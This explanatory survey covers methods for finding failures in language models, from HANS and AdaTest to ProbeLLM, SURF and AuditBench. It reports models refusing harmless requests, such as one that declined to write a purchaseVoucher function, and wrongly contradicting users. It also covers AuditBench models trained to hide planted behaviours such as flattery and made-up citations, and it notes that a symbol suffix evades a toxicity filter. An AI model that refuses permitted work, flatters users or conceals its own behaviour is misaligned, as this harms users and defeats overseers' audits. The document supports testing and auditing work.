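McCoy and colleagues tested BERT and three older models, all trained on MultiNLI. The models were nearly always right where the shortcuts worked, but where they failed, accuracy was below 10% in most cases, although guessing would score 50%. BERT scored about 84% on MultiNLI's own test set but 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

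The items were hard for some people, but difficulty alone doesn't predict the pattern of the models' errors. Crowdworkers got 76% of a sample right, compared with the 92% that another study found for crowdworkers on MultiNLI, while three linguists averaged 97%. The crowdworkers did about equally well whether the right answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%). The models' errors were almost all on items where the right answer was not entailment, as the shortcut predicts.

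McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 items built from the HANS templates, about 8% of MultiNLI's size, to the training data. This greatly raised most scores on HANS and left BERT's MultiNLI score about the same. The models may have partly memorised the templates, so the researchers repeated the training with some kinds of item held back. BERT did well on a few of the missing kinds. However, its score fell to 0% on passive sentences that do entail the hypothesis, probably because it had learned a new shortcut from the passives still in the training data, many of which did not entail their hypotheses.

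### Withdrawn opinions

*SYNTHEVAL* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) tests a RoBERTa sentiment model that other researchers had trained on 15 datasets. The model labelled 92.4% of the SST-2 validation items correctly. It was then tested on sentences built from a template, such as "I thought this book was awful. I was wrong." The expected label is positive because the writer takes back the criticism, but the model chose it only 10.17% of the time.

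The most plausible explanation is that the model relies on the adjective and gives too little weight to the sentence that reverses it. Results on related templates support this. With "I was wrong" at the beginning, accuracy was 0.56% when the writer withdrew criticism and 10.86% when the writer withdrew praise, so the model followed the adjective about 90% of the time or more, whether it was positive or negative. With "I was wrong" at the end, accuracy on withdrawn praise rose to 57.29%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that film critics withdraw praise more often than criticism, so the model would have seen more examples of it, but this is a guess. They also overstate the result by calling the model highly accurate on withdrawn praise, since 57.29% is not far above chance.

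The expected label is slightly strict too. Someone who wrongly thought a book was awful might now think it is average. CheckList accepts either positive or neutral for comparable sentences. This model had only two labels, but negative is still clearly wrong.

Zhao and colleagues found the withdrawn-opinion pattern by comparing the target model with another language model, LLaMA2 7B. They had LLaMA2 write 100,000 sentences, each from a prompt of five words taken from film reviews. Both models then classified every sentence, and the researchers sorted the sentences by how much the two disagreed. People examined the 10,000 largest disagreements for recurring phrases and turned 12 patterns into templates with known answers. The known answers are needed because a disagreement alone doesn't show which model is wrong.

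Some patterns appeared in only one model. A smaller model, DistilBERT, labelled every version of "I was blown away by this book" negative, while RoBERTa got 98.8% of them right. Other patterns were never made into templates. For example, both target models often misread irony, but Zhao and colleagues couldn't find a sentence frame that would reliably produce it.

### A language model that proposes tests

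In SynthEval, people read the disagreements only after the language model has finished writing. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) describes AdaTest, which lets a person steer the language model as it writes.

1. The tester starts a topic, such as "sensitive statements that are not negative", with a few tests. Each test pairs an input with a requirement, for example that the target model must not label "I am a black woman" negative. The target model may pass all of them.
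2. The program picks about seven tests from the topic and puts them in a prompt to a language model, GPT-3 in the experiments. It favours tests that the target model failed or nearly failed, and tends to place these last, where they influence the output most.
3. GPT-3 proposes more tests of the same kind, typically 25 to 150 at a time.
4. The target model runs on all of them, and the program sorts them by how badly it did. For a sentiment model, the score might be the probability it gave to the forbidden label.
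5. The tester looks only at the top few, rejects those with a wrong expectation and files the rest, often in new subtopics.
6. The accepted tests go into the next prompt, so the proposals move toward inputs that the tester considers valid and the target model gets wrong.

Ribeiro and Lundberg started one such topic from CheckList items that had revealed no failures of this kind in the commercial sentiment models. After one round of proposals, they found that Microsoft's model labelled "I am a racial minority" negative. GPT-3 also generated "I am tired of being silenced" with the requirement that it not be labelled negative. A person has to reject that test because the sentence is negative.

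The search can approach a failure gradually. One participant began with "This is not good", which Microsoft's model correctly scored 0 for positive sentiment. As the participant accepted suggestions, the score rose to 0.28 for "I didn't think the pizza was any good" and eventually to 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good", so the model was confidently wrong about an ordinary sentence.

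Ten people with experience in machine learning tried to find failures in Microsoft's sentiment model and in GPT-2, an older text generator. Each did eight tasks of eight minutes, some with AdaTest and some with CheckList. Excluding invalid tests and near-duplicates, they found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. Eight minutes is a short time to design a good CheckList template, so the advantage could well be smaller in a longer session.

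Another 24 people with no technical background looked for harmless political statements that a content-moderation model would label as toxic. For each topic, they spent five minutes with a tool similar to Dynabench, which scored their text after every keystroke, and then ten minutes with AdaTest. They found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. Practice may explain some of this difference, since AdaTest always came second. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice increased the rate by a factor of 2.5 at most, which would still leave roughly a fourfold gain.

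The participants wrote on behalf of both progressives and conservatives. When they wrote for the side they didn't belong to, people from that side were only half as likely to say they might post the statement. Testers can still misjudge what other people would say, even when a tool makes testing quicker.

*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* followed up on how people use such a tool.

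In that 2023 paper, researchers watched experts think aloud while testing a model, and turned the experts' strategies into ready-made prompts that a tester can send to the language model. They then observed industry practitioners using the extended tool, AdaTest++, and concluded that it helped them make sense of failures and tell the language model what they wanted. Such sessions are good evidence of how people work, but weaker evidence of how many more failures the tool helps them find.

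### Repairs and the new errors they cause

AdaTest also has an outer loop, in which a developer trains the model on the failures and then searches again. The second search matters because the first repair often overcorrects. After training on neutral statements about immigration, a sentiment model began to label nearly every statement about immigration neutral, including "I oppose the Muslim ban". The tester can find these new errors in the next round and add them to the training data.

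Ribeiro and Lundberg compared training on AdaTest data with training on CheckList's template sentences. They chose six topics to repair in a model that decides whether two questions are duplicates, and six in a sentiment model. The AdaTest data usually fixed the chosen topics, and some others, without breaking any. The template data often broke topics that had worked before. AdaTest data from the first round alone often did too, which suggests that the repeated search accounts for much of the benefit.

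The difference also appeared on harder data from other sources. On PAWS, a set of confusingly similar sentence pairs, the duplicate-question model scored 44.4% before repair, 32.9% after training on templates and 53.8% after training on AdaTest data. On DynaSent, a sentiment dataset, the figures were 62.0%, 63.0% and 67.0%, in the same order. Accuracy on ordinary validation data fell by one percentage point or less in all four cases.

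A company team building a detector for tasks in emails and meeting notes had already used CheckList and GPT-3 to find and repair errors. This had raised the detector's F1 on two new datasets from 51.4 to 65.6 and from 54.4 to 66.0. One team member then spent about three hours repairing the detector with AdaTest, which raised the scores to 77.3 and 76.5. Both efforts used the same version of GPT-3, so the further improvement came from how the team used it.

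### Which changes matter for which task

In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) applied the same set of changes to several tasks to find out which variations are worth trying when testing time is limited. GPT-4o made the edits, which ranged from misspellings to a rewrite in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore. People checked the edits, leaving around 100 edited items for each change and task.

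The reported score is *U* = (100/*N*) Σ |*m*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ|, where *N* is the number of pairs, *o*ᵢ is 1 if the model got the original item right and 0 if not, and *m*ᵢ is the same for the edited item. *U* counts changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right. If a model gets 80 of 100 original items right, then after the edits gets ten of those wrong and ten of the other 20 right, its accuracy is still 80% but *U* is 20.

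The table gives the average *U* for some of the changes. The first two tasks, finding names in text and deciding whom a pronoun refers to, were run on eight models from BERT to GPT-5. The other two, solving school mathematics problems and following instructions with checkable requirements (such as using two bullet points), were run on only the five larger models.

| Change | Names | Pronouns | Mathematics | Instructions |
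|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names and items from under-represented regions | 25.8 | 8.2 | 4.0 | 10.8 |
| Capital letters | 11.5 | 7.6 | 2.2 | 9.1 |
| Misspellings | 5.0 | 5.5 | 0.8 | 5.8 |
| Active to passive | 7.7 | 26.2 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Negation | 7.4 | 24.4 | 12.8 | 23.2 |
| Singlish | 8.5 | 15.8 | 3.0 | 12.8 |
| Average of all changes tested | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.9 | 10.5 |

Unfamiliar names and places mattered most for finding names, although in most of those cases the edit made the name easier to find. Sentence structure mattered for pronouns but hardly at all for mathematics. Only negation caused much trouble in mathematics, where it often changed the right answer. Otmakhova and colleagues think the models were partly recalling memorised problems. GPT-5 did best in mathematics, with a *U* of 7.0 for negation, but its *U* reached 22.4 on pronouns and 23.0 on instructions. Telling GPT-5 the type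 of edit did not consistently improve its results.

Larger models were not consistently steadier. On the mathematics problems, average *U* fell from 10.8 for the smallest version of Llama 3.1 to 4.2 for the middle one, then rose to 5.5 for the largest. For negation, the three scores were 22, 17 and 18. DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before it answers, had the highest average *U* of all eight models on finding names, at 13.0.

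With 100 items, a *U* of 10 has a margin of error of about six points either way, so small differences between these figures mean little. *U* also compares two separate answers, so a model that varies its answers to an unchanged prompt would score above zero. This variation could account for some of the instability on instructions, where even a misspelling gave a *U* of 5.8. The large effects, such as those of negation and the passive, are much harder to explain this way. All the models have since been superseded, so the scores are most useful as a guide to what to test in a newer one.

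### Wrong expectations and untested ideas

An edited item is useful only if its expected answer is right, and an edit can change the correct answer without anyone noticing. FLUKE illustrates a synonym swap by replacing "suspect" with "doubt", but in "I suspect he is lying" that swap reverses the meaning. An invariance test built on it would mark a model wrong for correctly changing its answer.

For the tasks with fixed labels, Otmakhova and colleagues used two rounds of checking to prevent this. People first rejected edits that were clumsy or hadn't made the intended change, and for most types of edit, 70% to 90% of items passed. People then labelled the edited items without seeing the original labels, and the researchers discarded any that were too ambiguous to label. Without these checks, faulty items could easily outnumber real failures, since many of the effects in the table are below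 10%.

Templates have a different problem. They keep the expected answer under control, but the sentences they produce don't sound like anything people write. For example, few customers would mention that it was a Tuesday between "I wouldn't say" and "that this pilot was great". In an extreme case, Zhao and colleagues found that a RoBERTa model for detecting toxic language recognised only 5.85% of hateful sentences when they added 60 to 70 random symbols to the end of each, but adding ten symbols made almost no difference. The longer string might help someone evade a filter, but the result is weak evidence of how the model handles ordinary posts.

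A template can also be too narrow to find a failure that occurs in ordinary text. Microsoft's sentiment model failed only 4% of a CheckList test that included clearly positive sentences, but people using AdaTest on the same topic soon found that the model labelled "I really liked this place" positive and "I really like this place" neutral. A template that used only the past tense would miss this error.

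The hardest limit to remove is that testers only check for problems they think of. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people two hours to test a duplicate-question model. Those with no guidance covered 3.2 capabilities on average and found 2.2 bugs that they rated as worth fixing. Those given a written list of capabilities covered 7.5 and found 5.5 such bugs. Adding templates and word suggestions led to about 40 times as many sentences per test, but raised the number of bugs only to 6.2. Most of the improvement therefore came from reminding people what to look for.

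Language models can suggest ideas that the tester hasn't thought of, but they also miss some errors. SynthEval shows people a sentence only if LLaMA2 and the target model disagree about it. If both models make the same mistake on a sentence, it stays near the bottom of the list and nobody reviews it.

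## Automatic search for inputs that fail

AdaTest and SynthEval generate test sentences automatically, but a person still reads them and decides where to look next. A search program can automate that decision, based on which earlier inputs the model got wrong. People then only have to supply the starting material and check the results.

Every query costs money, so the program has a budget, which it can easily waste by finding the same failure repeatedly. Huang and colleagues, who developed ProbeLLM, express the aim as a score, *U* = Σ min(*n*ₖ, *m*), where *n*ₖ is the number of failures found in failure mode *k* and *m* is the most that can count for any one mode. If *m* is 5, a search that finds 40 leap-year errors and nothing else scores 5, while a search that finds 20 failures spread evenly over four failure modes scores 20. A program can't maximise this score directly, because nobody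 knows which failures belong together until the search is over. ProbeLLM therefore has two simpler aims, to return to places where the model has already failed and to keep trying new ones.

These two aims compete for the same queries. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines and doesn't know which pays best. Each coin the gambler puts into the best machine so far can't be used to learn about the others. In a search for failures, a "machine" can be anything from a single question to a whole topic.

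### ProbeLLM's tree of questions

ProbeLLM starts with benchmark questions that the target model got wrong and uses them to grow two trees of new questions. New questions in the macro tree move to different topics, while those in the micro tree are small variations on earlier questions.

The program keeps two counts for every node *u*. *N*(*u*) is the number of new questions that grew from *u*, directly or further down the branch, and *E*(*u*) is the number of those that the model got wrong. The estimated failure rate is *p̂*(*u*) = *E*(*u*)/*N*(*u*). At each fork, the program scores every branch *v* below *u* with a rule called an upper confidence bound, or UCB:

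UCB(*v*) = *p̂*(*v*) + β √(log *N*(*u*) / *N*(*v*))

The first term favours branches that have often produced failures. The second favours branches with few visits, and the weight β sets how much this matters. (The program treats a count of zero as 1, so it never divides by zero.)

Suppose β is 0.5 and the parent node has 12 visits. Branch A has produced 6 failures in 10 visits, and branch B has produced 1 in 2. A scores 0.60 + 0.5√(2.48/10) = 0.85, while B scores 0.50 + 0.5√(2.48/2) = 1.06. The program picks B despite its lower failure rate, because two visits are too few to estimate that rate well. If the model gets the next question in B right, B's score drops to 0.80 and the program returns to A, which is still at 0.85.

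A full round works as follows.

1. The program uses the UCB rule to choose between the macro and micro trees.
2. It moves down the chosen tree, applying the rule at each fork, until it reaches a question that has room for another follow-up.
3. A second language model, the generator, writes a new question based on that one. Huang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 in their main experiments.
4. The generator works out the reference answer, and can search the web or run Python code to find or check it.
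5. The target model answers the question, and a judge compares its answer with the reference.
6. The program updates the counts for every node on the path.

In the macro tree, the program also steers the generator away from topics the search has already covered. It groups all the questions so far by similarity of meaning, takes the most typical question from each group, and prompts the generator to write about something different from all of them. In the micro tree, the generator makes a controlled change, such as swapping one name for another.

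The UCB rule counts repeated failures the same as new ones. Variety comes from the macro tree's instructions and the exploration term, so the micro tree can still use many queries on near-copies of one error.

Huang and colleagues justify the local search with a calculation. Suppose the model fails on at least a share *p* of the close variants of a question it got wrong. Then the probability that *n* independent variants include another failure is at least 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.2, ten variants give at least an 89% chance. They describe this as identifying the failure mode, which is too strong, because the model can fail on two similar questions for different reasons. The calculation also assumes independent variants, but variants that one generator writes from one question aren't fully independent.

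### What ProbeLLM found

Huang and colleagues ran ProbeLLM on 12 models, with 100 new questions for each of five benchmarks: MMLU, SuperGLUE (language understanding), MBPP (short Python problems), HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). Error rates ranged from 31%, for GPT-oss-20b on questions derived from SuperGLUE, to 90%, for Llama-3.1-8B on questions derived from MBPP. Averaged over the five benchmarks, GPT-oss-20b failed 37% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 80%.

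Huang and colleagues also compared ProbeLLM with two older methods, using Llama-3.1-8B as the target. AutoDetect sorts a model's poor answers into topics and writes harder questions on each, while PAIR keeps rewriting a single question to make the model do worse. The model's error rates ranged from 71% to 90% on ProbeLLM's questions, 38% to 67% on AutoDetect's and 35% to 46% on PAIR's. The comparison probably favors ProbeLLM, because it started from questions the model had already failed, while the other two started from a sample of benchmark questions. PAIR was also designed to attack models, not to map their weaknesses, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge.

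The number of different kinds of failure is more informative than the error rate. A clustering program sorted about 240 of Llama's failures on the existing benchmarks into 4 groups, and about the same number of its failures on ProbeLLM's questions into 19. So most of ProbeLLM's extra failures were not copies of one another, at least by the program's measure of similarity. When Huang and colleagues compared successive OpenAI models on four of the benchmarks, the average error rate fell from 75% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 29% for GPT-5.2, and the number of groups fell from 16 to 5.

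These error rates also depend on which model writes the questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 20% of the MBPP-based questions written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 71% of those written by Llama-3.3-70B. Huang and colleagues take such results as a sign that ProbeLLM works with different generators. But Llama is the weaker model, and it may simply have written more faulty questions or wrong reference answers.

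Human checkers agreed with the judge on every answer they reviewed, and found 93.6% of the reference answers correct. The remaining 6.4% matter most for strong models. If the models' answers to those questions were all marked as failures, they would account for about a fifth of GPT-oss-20b's 31% error rate on SuperGLUE and 7% of Llama's 90% error rate on MBPP.

ProbeLLM is cheap enough to run often. The average cost was less than $0.10 per test item, even with GPT-5.2 as the generator.

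### SURF's search by features

ProbeLLM can only use questions that have a definite right answer. It isn't designed to catch a model that replies to a remark about the weather with computer code, because the code may contain no factual error. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes SURF, a program that instead searches for violations of a written rubric.

The title refers to post-training, the stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Developers assemble the data for this stage from separate chunks, such as coding exercises or examples of when to refuse, and a model can learn accidental patterns from each. If the coding exercises happen to use formal language, the model may answer formal questions with code. Murray and colleagues also built a companion program, TURF, that traces such failures to the training data.

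SURF learns which attributes tend to appear in prompts that cause failures, rather than building a tree. An attribute is a short description of a prompt, such as "The query is in Russian".

1. The tester writes a rubric that describes the unwanted behaviour and says when the same behaviour would be appropriate.
2. The program draws up to five attributes from a long list. Murray and colleagues compiled theirs from the training prompts of Tülu 3, a model whose developers have published its training data.
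3. A language model writes a prompt that fits all the attributes drawn. One round typically produces 360 prompts.
4. The target model replies to each prompt, and a judge scores the reply from 0 to 100 for how badly it violates the rubric. A score above 70 means a clear failure.
5. The program adds the results to a replay buffer, which keeps only the highest-scoring prompts from all rounds so far.
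6. The program recalculates how often to draw each attribute and begins another round.

For a rubric about wrongly contradicting the user, one high-scoring prompt asked whether the model remembered Article 33 of China's Veterans' Law. The model dismissed the question as a fabricated attempt to get around its safety rules, and the judge gave the reply a score of 91. The judge's instructions favour surprising replies and realistic prompts, so a failure on a nonsensical prompt should score low.

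The weight of an attribute *a* is the sum of the scores of all the buffered prompts that used it:

*w*(*a*) = Σ *s*ⱼ · **1**[*a* ∈ *A*ⱼ]

Here *s*ⱼ is the score of prompt *j*, *A*ⱼ is its set of attributes, and **1**[...] equals 1 if the statement inside the brackets is true and 0 if not. Suppose the buffer holds three prompts. One scored 90 and used attributes *a* and *b*, another scored 80 and used *a* and *c*, and the last scored 40 and used *b* and *c*. The weights are 90 + 80 = 170 for *a*, 90 + 40 = 130 for *b* and 80 + 40 = 120 for *c*. Dividing each weight by the total of 420 gives about a 40% chance of drawing *a*, 31% for *b* and 29% for *c*.

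If the next round produces a prompt with *a* and *b* that scores 85, that prompt replaces the one that scored 40 in the buffer. The weights become 255, 175 and 80, and the probability of drawing *c* falls to 16%, so the search begins to concentrate on prompts that combine *a* and *b*.

An attribute that appears in none of the buffered prompts has a weight of zero, so the program won't draw it again in that run. It may have missed the buffer only because of the other attributes it was first combined with. Running the search several times reduces this problem, because each run starts with a new random draw and can settle on different attributes. Murray and colleagues typically run 15 searches in parallel.

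### Reading SURF's results

Murray and colleagues searched seven models for five behaviours that are useful in some settings and wrong in others. "Code" means writing code nobody needs, and "analysis" means focusing on a task and ignoring something more important, such as the user's distress. "Mathematics" means using mathematical language where it isn't relevant, "rebuttal" wrongly contradicting the user, and "refusal" turning down a harmless request. The table gives the percentage of 75 search outputs that violated the rubric.

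| Model | Refusal | Rebuttal | Analysis | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 52 | 12 | 28 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 39 | 91 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 9 | 39 | 32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 23 | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | 13 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100 | 13 | 60 | 4 | 24 |
| Tülu 3 | 97 | 85 | 100 | 47 | 13 |

These figures are failure rates on the prompts SURF selected, not in ordinary use. The 100 for Claude Haiku 4.5 means that all 75 selected prompts led to an unjustified refusal. With the typical settings, a search that settles after 5 to 15 rounds tries between 27,000 and 81,000 prompts, and the 75 are among the worst it found.

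A low figure is also hard to interpret. Opus 4.5's 1% for refusals may mean that it rarely refuses harmless requests, or that the search did not find the prompts it refuses. Murray and colleagues leave both explanations open for the low mathematics scores. They also used Opus 4.5 as a judge, and it may have been lenient toward its own replies. Tülu 3 has the highest figure in three of the five columns, but the search may have had an advantage with this model because the attributes came from Tülu 3's training prompts.

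Individual outputs are easier to act on than the percentages. Sonnet 4.5 refused to help write a function called purchaseVoucher for a website, apparently because words like "voucher" and "invoice" suggested fraud. GPT-5.1 turned a list of suggestions for sunny, rainy and snowy days into a program. Opus 4.5 treated a parent's message about accidentally locking their son in his room as a riddle.

Failures like these could be flukes, so Murray and colleagues tested whether they would recur. They took the top 45 prompts from each search, reworded each one 20 times without changing its substance, and collected 100 replies to each version. In most of the searches, though again not in mathematics, the models still failed in tens of percent of the replies, only slightly less often than with the original wording.

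In most of the experiments, the models received a single prompt with nothing before it. Murray and colleagues also tried adding the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, which are long instructions the model reads before the user's message. The failures then became much rarer but didn't disappear. A company that uses a model with its own instructions should therefore run the search with those instructions in place.

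### Other ways to choose the next input

Self-Challenge, an earlier method, searches for descriptions of failures that can be used to generate new failures. In *See What LLMs Cannot Answer*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 189 questions it had failed, along with its own answers and the correct ones, and asked it to describe the patterns, of which it produced 14. GPT-4 then wrote 40 new questions for each pattern, people noted which ones it got wrong, and GPT-4 used their notes to rewrite the description. After two rounds, Chen and colleagues dropped the patterns for which GPT-4 consistently got fewer than half of the new questions wrong, which left eight.

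The rewriting mainly made vague descriptions specific. For example, the original description of one pattern was that GPT-4 struggles with complex sentences. The revised version included the grammatical relationships to ask about, examples, and a warning against questions that only test facts.

GPT-4 wrote 2,400 questions from the eight patterns, and the researchers removed 565 that didn't fit their pattern or had no single answer. GPT-4 answered 44.96% of the remaining 1,835 correctly. Claude 3 Sonnet answered 24.47% correctly and Llama-3-70B 23.32%, so the patterns aren't specific to GPT-4. The comparison between models is less reliable, because people wrote the reference answers with GPT-4's help, and GPT-4 also judged the other models' answers.

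*Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (Xu, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) shows that a search can also look for existing texts, in this case web texts that translation systems handle badly. It divides the web into about 3,200 topics and treats each one as a slot machine. Each pull finds a text on the topic and has several systems translate it into four languages. The payout is the text's difficulty, calculated as 100 minus an automatic quality score.

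The ε-greedy rule is simpler than UCB. With probability ε, the program tries a topic it has never sampled. Otherwise, it returns to the topic with the highest average difficulty so far. A cap on samples per topic matters because a greedy search without one got stuck on a single topic. After 4,500 pulls, about 6% of the number needed to sample every topic fully, the program had found ten topics that were almost as hard as the ten hardest overall.

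The hardest topic, the difference between prison and jail, had a difficulty of 39.5. The hardest section of WMT 2025, a standard translation benchmark, had a difficulty of 17.3, even though its texts were about five times as long. Difficulty can also come from the language rather than the model. For example, a language may have no matching pair of words for "prison" and "jail", which would make the text hard for a human translator too.

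Because a Gemini model did the scoring, the search might have found texts that were difficult only by that model's scoring. Xu and colleagues checked with MetricX, a separate quality measure, and its difficulty score also rose, from 8.03 to 12.7 over the first 6,000 steps. They found no benefit in estimating a topic's difficulty from topics with similar keywords. This suggests that a failure on one topic is a poor guide to where else to look. It doesn't contradict ProbeLLM's assumption that failures cluster, since close variants of one question have far more in common than two neighbouring topics do.

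All these searches look for the worst inputs they can find. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, look for inputs that a model gets right about half the time, to measure how capable the model is. Their program combines a basic request with complications, such as a length limit or a user who argues back, and gives each combination a reward of 1 − 2|*p̂* − 0.5|, where *p̂* is the share of attempts the model passes. An item it passes half the time earns 1, one it passes 80% of the time earns 0.4, and one it always passes earns 0. If an item is too easy, the program tends to add more complications next time. An item that the model always fails also earns 0, so someone looking for bugs would want a different reward.

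In *Learning What to Fail On*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2026) use a bandit at a later stage, after their program has collected failures and sorted them into groups. The bandit learns which groups to retrain the model on. A group earns a higher reward if retraining on it improves the model's results on a validation set without making it worse at what it could already do or using too much data. They report that this raised a RoBERTa model's accuracy on Adversarial NLI from 75.04% to 80.95%. That starting score is surprisingly high. In the original Adversarial NLI experiments, the RoBERTa model scored under 50% on two of the three rounds, so the results are hard to compare.

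Finally, a developer can train a model to do the searching. Chowdhury and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce did this in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (2025), which also proposes a way to bound how often a behaviour occurs. They trained their investigator models with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Murray and colleagues object that this method needs access to the target model's internals and explores less freely, because someone has to train an investigator first. SURF only needs to send prompts and read replies.

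### Testing search on planted flaws

None of these results shows how many failures a search missed, because nobody has a complete list of a real model's flaws. One solution is to plant a known flaw in a model and check whether a search finds it.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 such models, built from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, making up citations or subtly opposing AI regulation. The researchers planted every behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displays the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the others on 40,000 invented documents that describe the behaviour.

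At first, the models trained on documents confessed their behaviour in response to about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations to about 9%, according to Sheshadri and colleagues' project summary. The researchers therefore trained all the models not to confess, using two methods. One showed them only good examples of not confessing, while the other, KTO, also penalised confessions. After KTO, confession rates were about 2% or less. Combining the two ways of planting a behaviour with the two ways of concealing it gives four versions of each behaviour, for a total of 56 models.

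Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 as an investigator agent, a language model that plans its own tests, runs them with software tools and decides what to try next. The agent could always chat with the target model and set the target's instructions, and in most experiments it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if a judge decided that any of the guesses was right. Each combination of model and tools had 16 runs.

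Ten guesses make a generous test. A developer who received the same list would have up to nine false leads to rule out.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Three of the extra tools changed how it could draw text from the target model:

- With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues.
- With user sampling, the model writes what a user might say next, which can reveal the kind of conversation it trained on.
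- With text completion, the model continues a piece of plain text outside any conversation.

None of these tools helped when the agent had to write every prompt itself, and success stayed between 34.5% and 35.0%. Sheshadri and colleagues then had another language model write many varied prompts for each technique and return all the results at once. Success rose to 51.6% for prefilling, 53.2% for user sampling and 58.0% for text completion, the highest of the 13 set-ups they tried. The techniques were the same in both versions, so the improvement probably came from the greater number and variety of prompts.

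Variety matters because a hidden behaviour may appear only with certain users. One model praised work enthusiastically only if the user came from Anthropic, so an agent that never claimed to work there would see nothing unusual. With user sampling, the model itself wrote messages in which the user claimed to be an Anthropic researcher. When the agent sent these back, the agent noticed the change in tone.

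### Using the model's internals

A tester with access to a model's internal activity might use it to guide the search. A sparse autoencoder, for example, breaks that activity down into features that people can interpret. Sheshadri and colleagues report that in a model that opposed AI regulation, the active features included themes such as AI governance and regulatory frameworks, even though the prompts were generic. The agent testing the model guessed that it had unusual opinions about regulation and wrote targeted questions to check. Without the autoencoder, the agent had never found this behaviour in models trained on documents and then with KTO.

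Such successes were uncommon. Across all 56 models, sparse autoencoders helped little. The five tools that used the models' internals raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models trained on documents and on good examples of concealment, but had almost no effect on those trained on conversations. One of the five, which altered the model's activity to make it more honest, made the agent less successful. With this tool, the agent succeeded in only 22.3% of runs across all 56 models.

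Part of the problem is how agents used their tools. Some tools reliably produced useful clues when researchers tested them separately, but agents often called a tool only five to ten times before going back to ordinary chat. They also sometimes followed false leads, or saw the hidden behaviour and didn't recognise it as the answer. A better search tool may therefore help little until agents also get better at interpreting what it finds.

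### From planted flaws to natural ones

How the researchers planted a flaw strongly affected whether the agent found it. On models trained on documents, text completion with many prompts succeeded in 86.6% of runs after the milder concealment training and 82.6% after KTO. Since all four versions had the same number of models, the overall figure of 58.0% implies an average of about 31% on the models trained on conversations. Testing only the document-trained models would therefore have made the tool look far better than it is.

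Before AuditBench, researchers had only a handful of models with planted flaws. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic report that an investigator agent working alone found a planted flaw in 13% of runs. Pooling the findings of several runs raised this to 42%. Four independent runs, each with a 13% chance of success, would succeed at least once 43% of the time, so repeated attempts could explain the improvement, although somebody still has to recognise which run was right.

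These percentages don't estimate the share of natural flaws that a search would find. Each AuditBench model has exactly one planted behaviour, and the agent knows there is something to look for. The behaviours also have short descriptions, which makes them easy to guess and mark. Natural failures can be much narrower. Tülu 3, for example, learned to deny true facts about inventions when a user asks about them in a particular form, because its training data used that form for false claims. An agent looking for a general tendency might never ask about an invention in that form.

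In another respect, natural flaws may be easier to find, because the AuditBench models were trained specifically to hide their behaviour, while Tülu 3 was not trained to hide its mistakes about inventions. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was much weaker than the strongest models available by late 2026, so a newer agent might do better on both kinds of flaw.

A tester can get some idea of what a search misses in an ordinary model by running a second search that works differently. If the second search finds mostly the same failure modes, there may be few left that either method can find. If it finds mostly new ones, there are probably many more. The closest thing to such a test is a comparison by Huang and colleagues, who report that ProbeLLM found most of the failure modes that existing benchmarks had revealed, plus many others. However, ProbeLLM started from failures on those same benchmarks,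 which made those failure modes easier to find again.

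## Finding failures in records of use and of agent runs

Two different searches can both miss a failure if their designers didn't think of the situation in which it occurs. Records of real use help because users supply the situations. They phrase requests badly, change their minds, run the code they receive and complain about it.

A company with a popular chatbot has far too many conversations to read, and hardly any come with a reference answer. Reviewers therefore need a signal that something went wrong in a particular conversation. They also need a diagnosis, because a user may be upset for reasons unrelated to the model. They then have to collect similar cases to find out whether the diagnosis describes a failure mode or an isolated error.

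### Conversations in which the user's mood worsens

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses changes in users' mood to find model failures. The idea is that people react when a model fails them, even if they don't realise it has. The method has four steps.

1. OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow it to use their data to improve its models.
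2. A language model acting as judge looks for conversations in which the user's mood worsens.
3. The judge considers whether ChatGPT did anything that might have caused the change, and quotes the conversation as evidence for its diagnosis.
4. Language models group the diagnoses and summarise each group.

In one case, a user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro that would delete selected data under certain conditions. The request didn't make clear whether to delete entire rows or only the cells in certain columns. ChatGPT assumed entire rows, and its code neither asked for confirmation nor made a backup. The user ran it and replied, surprised and annoyed, that it had deleted all their data. A judge that saw just the request and the code could easily have passed the answer, because only the user's reply shows that the assumption was wrong.

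Other failures appear only over a whole conversation. In one conversation, ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row by offering to do the obvious next step instead of doing it, until the user told it to stop. Any one of those replies would have looked harmless in a test of single questions.

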